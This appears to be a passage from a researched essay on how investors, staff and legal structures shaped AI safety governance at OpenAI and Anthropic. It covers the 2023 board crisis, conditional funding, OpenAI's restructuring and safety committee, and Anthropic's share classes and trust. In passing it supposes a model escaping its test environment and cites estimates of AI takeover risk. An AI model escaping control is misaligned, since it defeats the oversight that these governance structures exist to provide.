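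By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could use it to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Meanwhile OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, recalled that Toner was the most supportive, that none of the others objected, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's 2019 promises allowed for such a merger, but Microsoft could probably have vetoed it.

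On Sunday the investors' campaign became public. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and others were working to reinstate Altman and replace the board. They were already considering new directors, including Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. OpenAI's directors rejected the investors' demands and hired Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

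*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had rejected a proposal from D'Angelo and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". At about 2:30 a.m. he asked Murati for news because "satya and others" were anxious. She replied that things were "very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She also told him the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

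On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised, which left only three directors holding out. Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

On Tuesday Altman negotiated the membership of a new board, and late that night OpenAI announced his return. By Wednesday 22 November he was chief executive again. The new board was Taylor, former US treasury secretary Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear called this the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders".

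### Microsoft's say over the new directors

While negotiating on Tuesday, Altman also texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. The first public version of the messages hid the candidates' names. Most of the names became public when Nadella testified in May 2026, and GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* lists them. Scott emphatically opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He also proposed Bing Gordon, until Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the following March.

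Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The messages do show Altman asking for Microsoft's views. He asked "can you guys live with it?" about Summers, whom Smith had called "too risky", and Summers joined anyway. Microsoft's influence therefore fell short of a veto. Its objections may have been enough to rule out a candidate when there were plenty of others, but Altman was willing to accept Summers to get a deal.

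Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". As far as the messages show, Microsoft was looking for steady directors with no ties to its rivals. Nothing in them suggests that it wanted directors who would release models faster, but nobody was looking for directors who would test models more carefully either.

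### What investors could offer or withhold

Before the crisis, Thrive had been organising a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported on the Monday that Thrive had not yet sent the money, was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, and might not go through with the deal if he didn't.

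Suppose an employee was planning to sell Thrive $1 million of shares at the $86 billion valuation. With Altman gone, Thrive could decline to buy them. The employee would probably not find another buyer at that price while staff were walking out. At the $29 billion valuation of early 2023, the same shares would have sold for about $337,000. The employee now had a financial reason to demand what Thrive was demanding, even if nobody from Thrive contacted them. Thrive may not have intended a threat, because any buyer would hesitate to pay an $86 billion valuation for a company that might be about to collapse. Staff did sell shares in early 2024, after Altman's return.

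Microsoft's job offer addressed a different problem, which was that employees who resign normally lose the shares they haven't yet earned. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unearned shares. It isn't clear how much of this the employees knew when they signed the letter, but they did know they could move to Microsoft together, and they wrote that in the letter.

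The offer also worried the venture funds. They might have been happy to back a new company led by Altman, but they couldn't if he worked for Microsoft, and their OpenAI shares might then be worth nothing, according to Beltran (2023) in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*. Some considered suing the directors. Vinod Khosla, whose fund was an early investor, said publicly that there would be a "multi-month legal battle" if D'Angelo didn't back down.

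Microsoft was better placed to withstand a collapse of OpenAI because it had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that the technology "just doesn't disappear" and that "we have agency", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft's shares closed at a record high on the Monday, after the company announced that it was hiring Altman. Nadella still called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing". He said his main fear was that OpenAI's people would start a new company or join a competitor.

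Microsoft also had two conditions for supporting Altman's return to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources: the board had to resign, and OpenAI had to change its governance so that nothing similar could happen again. Nadella publicly called for governance changes the same day (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft got most of the first condition, since three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left. It got less of the second, since the nonprofit kept control and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

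Computing power was potentially the strongest source of influence over OpenAI, but there is the least evidence that anyone used it. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's machines, and Mollman noted that Microsoft had not necessarily delivered all the money it had committed. But Nadella and Shear both insisted that the partnership was solid, according to Fortune (2023), and GeekWire's account of the court documents mentions no threat to cut OpenAI off. Even without a threat, the directors would have had to consider that Microsoft might do so.

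### What the trial settled

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. On 18 May 2026 a jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

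According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. They didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar, so the verdict depended on events well before the crisis. Nobody asked the jury whether investors had forced the board to take Altman back, so the verdict isn't evidence either way.

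The testimony and the messages should both be read with some care. GeekWire described the documents released before the trial as a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support its case. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the judge didn't want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI. The trial was therefore a poor way to find out whether the crisis had made OpenAI's models less safe.

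Almost every witness had a personal stake in how the events were described. Altman and Nadella's company, Microsoft, were defendants. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision they were explaining. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever gave his deposition nearly two years after the events and couldn't remember many of the details. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

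Messages sent during the crisis were written before memories could fade, but the people sending them were negotiating. When Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, for instance, she was paraphrasing their position to the other side.

### Investors, staff or the board's own mistakes

The order of events suggests that investor pressure alone was not enough to sway the board. Investors lobbied the directors all weekend, but the directors still hired Shear on Sunday night and gave way only after the staff letter. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his decision "a Hail Mary". Toner apparently saw that prospect differently. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would not survive without Altman, she answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission.

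Investors influenced the staff revolt. Some people resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so loyalty to Altman or anger at the board must explain part of it, although the tender offer already existed by then. But 700 people could threaten to leave together much more convincingly once a company worth trillions had offered to hire them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes a similar argument about employees and cloud suppliers, whose interests the capped-profit structure did little to restrain. The effect of the tender offer is harder to judge than that of Microsoft's job offer, because employees who were loyal to Altman and employees who needed the money would have signed the same letter. Sutskever, who owned shares himself, said he hadn't worried about losing them.

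The directors also made things much easier for their opponents. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation for the dismissal. The employees didn't get one either, and Murati was best placed to give it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she didn't realize that she was the wind", and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the decision.

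The board's best chance was probably to explain itself promptly and in detail, which might have split the staff. Doing so would have been risky because so much of the memo was secondhand, and it wouldn't have replaced the money from the tender offer or stopped Microsoft from hiring people. Most plausibly, the staff's threat decided the outcome, Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, and the board's silence gave employees little reason to resist either.

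The nonprofit kept its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, even after OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure in 2025. Musk's lawyer used texts from the crisis to question whether it could exercise that right in practice, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. In 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, and Campbell's team, AGI Readiness. Campbell linked these changes to OpenAI's growing focus on commercial products, but in the reports of her testimony she didn't say that any investor had asked for them.

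## The funding contracts that required OpenAI to restructure

Less than a year after Altman's return, investors began making their funding conditional on changes to OpenAI's structure. In November 2023 they had relied mostly on informal power. The new contracts gave them a legal right to withhold money or ask for it back if OpenAI missed a deadline for those changes.

### The $6.6 billion round of October 2024

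In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The investors received convertible notes that would turn into shares only if OpenAI changed its structure, according to The Star's *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024). Verdict reported that OpenAI also had to remove the caps on investors' returns.

News outlets gave different accounts of what would happen if OpenAI failed to restructure within two years. Verdict reported that investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation. Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that investors could withdraw their money. The Peak, citing the New York Times, reported that the investment would become debt. These accounts may describe the same terms, since an investor who can demand repayment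 is much like a lender.

OpenAI could not have repaid $6.6 billion out of earnings, because it expected to lose more than $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.6 billion. Renegotiating would also have been expensive. If investors had halved the valuation, their money would have bought about 8.4% of OpenAI instead of 4.2%.

### SoftBank's deadline

The next round was six times as large, at $40 billion, and valued OpenAI at $300 billion (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*). SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that led the round, published the main terms in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April 2025, and up to $30 billion more in December if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. Otherwise,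 the second payment would be $10 billion.

A waterfall is the order in which a company distributes its profits. OpenAI's waterfall entitled investors to their capped returns first and the nonprofit to the rest. SoftBank wanted OpenAI to replace these claims on profits with shares.

The reported total without a restructuring was therefore $20 billion instead of $40 billion. However, SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the investment to other investors, and under its terms, their contributions would not reduce SoftBank's own second payment if OpenAI missed the deadline. OpenAI might then have received $30 billion, provided the other investors still wanted to pay.

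### What a missed deadline would have cost

The next table combines the two rounds, assuming that the other investors in SoftBank's round would not have made up any of the shortfall and that everyone in the 2024 round would have asked for repayment.

| Source of money | Both deadlines met | Only SoftBank's missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's round | $40.0bn | $20.0bn | $20.0bn |
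| October 2024 round | $6.6bn | $6.6bn | $0 |
| Total | $46.6bn | $26.6bn | $20.0bn |

At worst, OpenAI would have lost $26.6 billion, or 57% of the funding. This was more than five times its expected loss for 2024, and OpenAI planned to spend much more on computing power.

OpenAI could have sought the missing $20 billion from new investors, who would have received about 6.7% of the company at SoftBank's price. But they would have known that OpenAI had just failed to restructure and needed the money. If they had insisted on half that price, they would have received 12.5%.

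It's less clear that investors would have carried out these threats. SoftBank agreed to invest at a price that valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. At that price, the 2024 investors' notes would have been worth about $10.9 billion as shares, so investors who asked for their $6.6 billion back would have given up a large gain. By October 2025 OpenAI's valuation was about $500 billion, and SoftBank still had the right to buy at the old price. If SoftBank had carried out its threat over a missed deadline, it would have given up that discount, although part of the $500 billion probably reflected an expectation that OpenAI would restructure. The threats were most serious if OpenAI's business faltered, when it would also have needed the money most.

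### The profit cap and the nonprofit's control

Removing the cap could be worth a huge amount to investors, but only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. For example, if the caps let investors and employees receive $1 trillion in total (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real one) and OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, about $4 trillion would have gone to the nonprofit under the old rules. With the 26% stake it held after the restructuring, the nonprofit would instead get $1.3 trillion, and the other shareholders would get $3.7 trillion.

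If the total payout were $500 billion, the cap would not matter. The nonprofit would get $130 billion from a 26% stake, compared with about $10 billion from the 2% stake it reportedly held before. In this example, the nonprofit does better under the new rules until the payout reaches about $1.35 trillion, and worse above that.

Investors who reached the cap would also have had no financial reason to accept more danger for the sake of further growth, because they would gain nothing from it. Removing the cap ended this restraint, which would have applied only after OpenAI had succeeded on a huge scale.

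OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. That cap would hardly have concerned SoftBank, since it would have allowed a return of $3 trillion on $30 billion, but later investors may have had lower caps. SoftBank probably also cared about the kind of asset it was buying. Under its contract, the restructuring would give it preferred shares, which would convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI went public.

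There is less evidence that investors insisted on ending the nonprofit's control. They had a reason to want this after November 2023, and the press described the 2024 condition as a conversion to a for-profit company. But SoftBank's published condition concerned only the waterfall. OpenAI's own plan of December 2024 went further than that condition. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education, with no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder.

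OpenAI's leaders may well have wanted this plan for their own reasons. A contract doesn't show which side first asked for a condition, and a deadline from investors can help managers persuade a regulator or a reluctant partner.

### Microsoft's consent

NBC Miami reported that SoftBank's condition increased the pressure on OpenAI to convert, and that the plan needed approval from Microsoft and California's attorney general. Microsoft's right to approve the plan came from the terms of its 2019 investment.

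SoftBank's deadline made that right more valuable. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if Microsoft held out past the end of the year, so it had a reason to offer concessions. Microsoft also had reasons to settle, because a lab short of money would be a worse customer and a less valuable investment. The talks took nearly a year and caused tension between the companies, according to Fortune (2025).

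Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI and rights to any AGI technology that OpenAI develops, which the old agreement had excluded. In return, Microsoft lifted a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise money. Microsoft's consent and SoftBank's condition affected safety indirectly, by changing who would profit from OpenAI's success and who could restrain its managers. Neither gave anyone a say over the testing or release of a model.

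### How the plan changed in May 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge any deal that transferred its assets for less than they were worth or abandoned their charitable purpose. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Much of the early debate was about how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up control. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $37.5 billion. In April 2025 a group called Not For Private Gain published an open letter against the plan, which former employees and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition also opposed. Musk was challenging the conversion in court.

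On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had an obvious interest in taking credit, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also said the company had made several changes because of its discussions with them. It is hard to tell how much the public campaign contributed, since the officials and the campaigners were asking for similar things at the same time.

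SoftBank paid anyway, and its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records the final payment on 26 December, five days before the deadline. Demand from other investors raised their part of the round from $10 billion to $11 billion, which brought the total to $41 billion. So although these investors may have preferred an end to the nonprofit's control, they did not need it badly enough to withhold their money.

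### The result in October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Employees and investors other than Microsoft together owned about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

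The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the new structure with the old one and with the abandoned plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
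| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

Investors got uncapped returns and ordinary shares that they could eventually sell on a stock exchange, but not the right to choose the board.

Investors did get a limited right to remove directors. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the $122 billion round of early 2026 diluted the Foundation's stake proportionally, to about 22%, then about 86% of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the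 replacement, so investors could remove a cautious director but couldn't appoint their own candidate.

### The safety conditions

California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's are nearly the same on safety.

Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the usual rule for a PBC. In the earlier example of a release decision, early release was worth $44.5 billion to shareholders on average. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that gain against the danger, while OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it.

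The clause still leaves directors plenty of discretion. A director who believes that a careless rival will otherwise build AGI first could approve an early release for the sake of the mission, and it would be hard to prove that they were really thinking about the share price. Directors also have to recognise when a decision concerns safety, and moving computing power from safety research to a new product might look like an ordinary budget decision. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

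Under clause 2, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares, which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up. Clause 7 requires the nonprofit's written consent before the PBC changes its stated mission, sells itself or, in most cases, issues new shares that can vote on directors. Without this requirement, a future investor offering money at a difficult time for the company could bargain for votes that dilute the nonprofit's control.

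Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a group of nonprofit directors. The committee has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The chair can't sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings. The first chair under the new structure is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

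The committee's power over work before a release is less certain. Its remit includes model development, and it can require precautions other than blocking releases. But halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names, and a model can cause harm inside the company, for example by escaping its test environment. A September 2024 document sets out the committee's authority in more detail, and Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for not publishing it.

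The attorneys general can enforce these promises. Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to study such a deal at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The attorneys general have no financial stake in OpenAI and its shareholders can't replace them, but they are elected politicians with many other cases.

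### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

When the deal closed, the nonprofit and PBC boards had the same members, except for Kolter. Transformer described these directors as largely deferring to Altman. A director who approves a launch on the PBC board is unlikely to overrule it on the nonprofit board. California's only remedies in the memorandum are a few separate directors and annual training for those who serve on both boards.

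Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them would be "effectively meaningless" as a means of control. It would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover bid by Musk. Like dual-class shares, such rights protect leaders whether they are cautious or reckless.

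The Foundation also has money at stake. Its warrant pays out only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raised concerns that this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed and might bias the safety committee's release decisions. The Foundation can't keep the proceeds as a private investor could, but directors who hope to spend them on curing diseases may still have reason to favour speed.

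Some critics thought the attorneys general had accepted far too little. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. He thought people who welcomed it were wrongly judging it against the December 2024 plan instead of what the nonprofit already had.

Not For Private Gain gave a more mixed verdict, calling the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule and the committee's power to stop a release. But it concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's charitable mission, and it criticized the loss of the profit caps and of the nonprofit's authority over AGI. The attorneys general preserved much that OpenAI had planned to give up, but the nonprofit still lost power it had held since 2019.

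### Changes since the restructuring

Not For Private Gain proposed several tests of whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. It called for directors to keep their two roles separate, the safety committee to have full-time staff, and the nonprofit to appoint an independent director with relevant expertise.

The first new directors of 2026 did little to separate the two boards, because they would join both. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince, who head the financial companies Nubank and BNY.

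In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He attends PBC board meetings as an observer without a vote, so he and Kolter are the two nonprofit-only directors that Delaware required by late October 2026. California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025 and so exclude Christiano.

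In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that by November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and that he said labs should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now".

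This is good evidence that the nonprofit was willing to appoint someone who might object to the company's plans. But he is one of several members, so the committee may not act on his objections. The work he wants labs to stop also happens long before a release, when the committee's power is least clear.

OpenAI has accepted another conditional investment. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into its early 2026 funding round, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. SoftBank added $30 billion in the same round, which was expected to raise its stake to about 13%. In contrast, SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions". Amazon's condition could affect safety more directly than the earlier ones did,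 because OpenAI can meet it by advancing its technology as well as by changing its legal or financial arrangements.

The restructuring has not yet led to a stock market listing. OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out going public that year. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

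Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing, partly because shares in Musk's SpaceX had fallen sharply soon after it listed. In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

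## What Anthropic's charter and prospectus leave its shareholders

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and a day later Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

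A company that lists its shares has to describe publicly who controls it, so Anthropic's charter and prospectus are good evidence of who has the legal right to force or block a safety decision. They are much weaker evidence of what founders, trustees and shareholders would do in a dispute, because many of the rules are new.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

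| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
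| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many of the shares exist, and Lichtenberg quotes a warning in the prospectus that they can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Figures in the same article imply that Anthropic had about 17 billion shares at the time of the filing, so an investor who bought the entire offering would own roughly 6% of the company and cast roughly 4% of the votes. The founders have about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 9% of the company between them. With their Class F shares included, they cast about 55% of the votes if they agree with one another.

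Class N shares keep the cloud companies out of shareholder votes only while those companies hold them. If Amazon sold its stake to unrelated investors, the shares would become Class A and the buyers could vote. The founders would keep the same voting power, because the buyers would split the existing 49.9% of votes with the other Class A holders.

Most of the co-founders have to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if Class A votes 60 to 40 for a resolution, Class F's votes split the same way and the resolution passes. This gives outside shareholders power when the founders are deadlocked.

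Class T and Class F votes apply to different elections, so they shouldn't be added together. The trust picks four of the seven directors, and the founders' share of the vote normally decides the other three. Because the founders control the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements for independent directors.

Class E has had the least attention, though employees may hold the deciding vote in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

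### The trust before the listing

The trust was less powerful at first. Morley and colleagues describe a design published in 2023 in which the number of directors the trust elected would rise in stages. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A group of stockholders that had owned enough of the company for long enough could hold the trustees to their duties by going to court to enforce the trust agreement.

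Before the trust had its board majority, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised the provision that let a supermajority of stockholders override the trust. Anthropic hadn't published the terms, and the article argued that the company hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The size of the supermajority seems to have changed over time. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries, an older charter offered two ways to amend the trust's powers. One required 75% of total voting power at first, and 85% from a year after the trust's powers were fully phased in. The other required the support of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Investors could therefore have blocked some changes and supported others, but the founders already had influence over amendments.

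Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the amended version that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary shares, which would end the trust's power, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops presumed that investors could still dissolve the trust through the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also appeared to have signed a voting agreement, also not public, that might restrict its choice of directors.

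That charter also gave investors more power than they have in the listed company. Holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture fund Spark Capital. Under an earlier version, either that director or 61% of the board had to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a secret agreement. The next table shows how the listing changed the election of directors, and what would happen if the founders' share ended.

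| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing | If Class F ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Founders' share | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Common shareholders (later Class A) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, already held the two common seats. The formal change therefore affected outside investors most, because they lost the only seat they could fill without the founders' help. Razavi was still a director at the time of the filing, but would need the founders' votes to stay after the listing.

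### Who can overrule the trust now

Some commentators have assumed that a large enough majority of investors can still remove the trust, while Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it "with the employees". The two claims may be about different powers, since overruling the trust on one appointment is much easier than abolishing it.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, gives the clearest account of the employees' role. One of the trust's four directors has a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. The committee can't do this with the trust's other three seats. Those three are not a majority of the seven-member board, so the trust's control of the board can depend on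 a seat that employees may fill.

Employees may also have a say in larger changes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which could include protections for the trust itself. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

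Outside investors almost certainly can't abolish the trust through an ordinary shareholder vote. Without the founders, they have about 45% of the votes, short of a simple majority and well short of 85%. The founders can't do it alone either. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust chooses most of the board. A class of shares also normally gets its own vote on an amendment that would reduce its rights.

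If the trust agreement still contains the 2023 override, its effect depends largely on whose shares count toward the supermajority. With an 85% threshold and every general vote counted, the founders would need about two-thirds of the other votes. If Class F didn't count, investors might be able to override the trust, which the rest of the structure seems to prevent. The evidence favours Mowshowitz's view of disputes over directors, but it doesn't settle who could dissolve the trust.

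### Large shareholders want a delayed model released

Suppose Anthropic's managers hold back a finished model for three months of tests, and funds that own 30% of the Class A shares want it released now. Those funds have about 15% of the general vote. They can propose a resolution, but it will fail if the founders oppose it, even if every other outside shareholder supports it. They also can't replace any directors. Amazon and Google may want the model for their own customers, but their Class N shares don't give them a vote on the matter.

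The funds could sue, because Delaware lets shareholders of a PBC do so if they think its directors have failed to strike the balance that the law requires. At a private PBC, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company, which would have been about $28 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price. At a listed PBC, they need only $2 million of shares, or about 24,100 shares at $83. The listing therefore made it far easier to bring a case, but not to win one. Directors are protected if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A three-month delay for testing would easily meet that test. A shareholder who thought a release was reckless could also sue, but would face the same test.

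Shareholders' informal power is harder to rule out, because the founders and employees lose money when the share price falls. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which the same fall would cost each of them about $400 million. That would make the price easier for them to ignore, but the charities that received their equity might still care about it, as would employees who own shares.

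Anthropic will probably need more money as well. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October. When it set the share price, Anthropic (2026) stated that existing holders were selling about 24 million of the shares, so the company received roughly $91.6 billion before fees. With the $26 billion that technology companies agreed to invest alongside the listing, it would have about $250 billion, against computing commitments that Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion. Revenue or investors will have to cover the difference. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The charter doesn't settle this, because it gives shareholders no power to force the release but doesn't give Anthropic another source of money.

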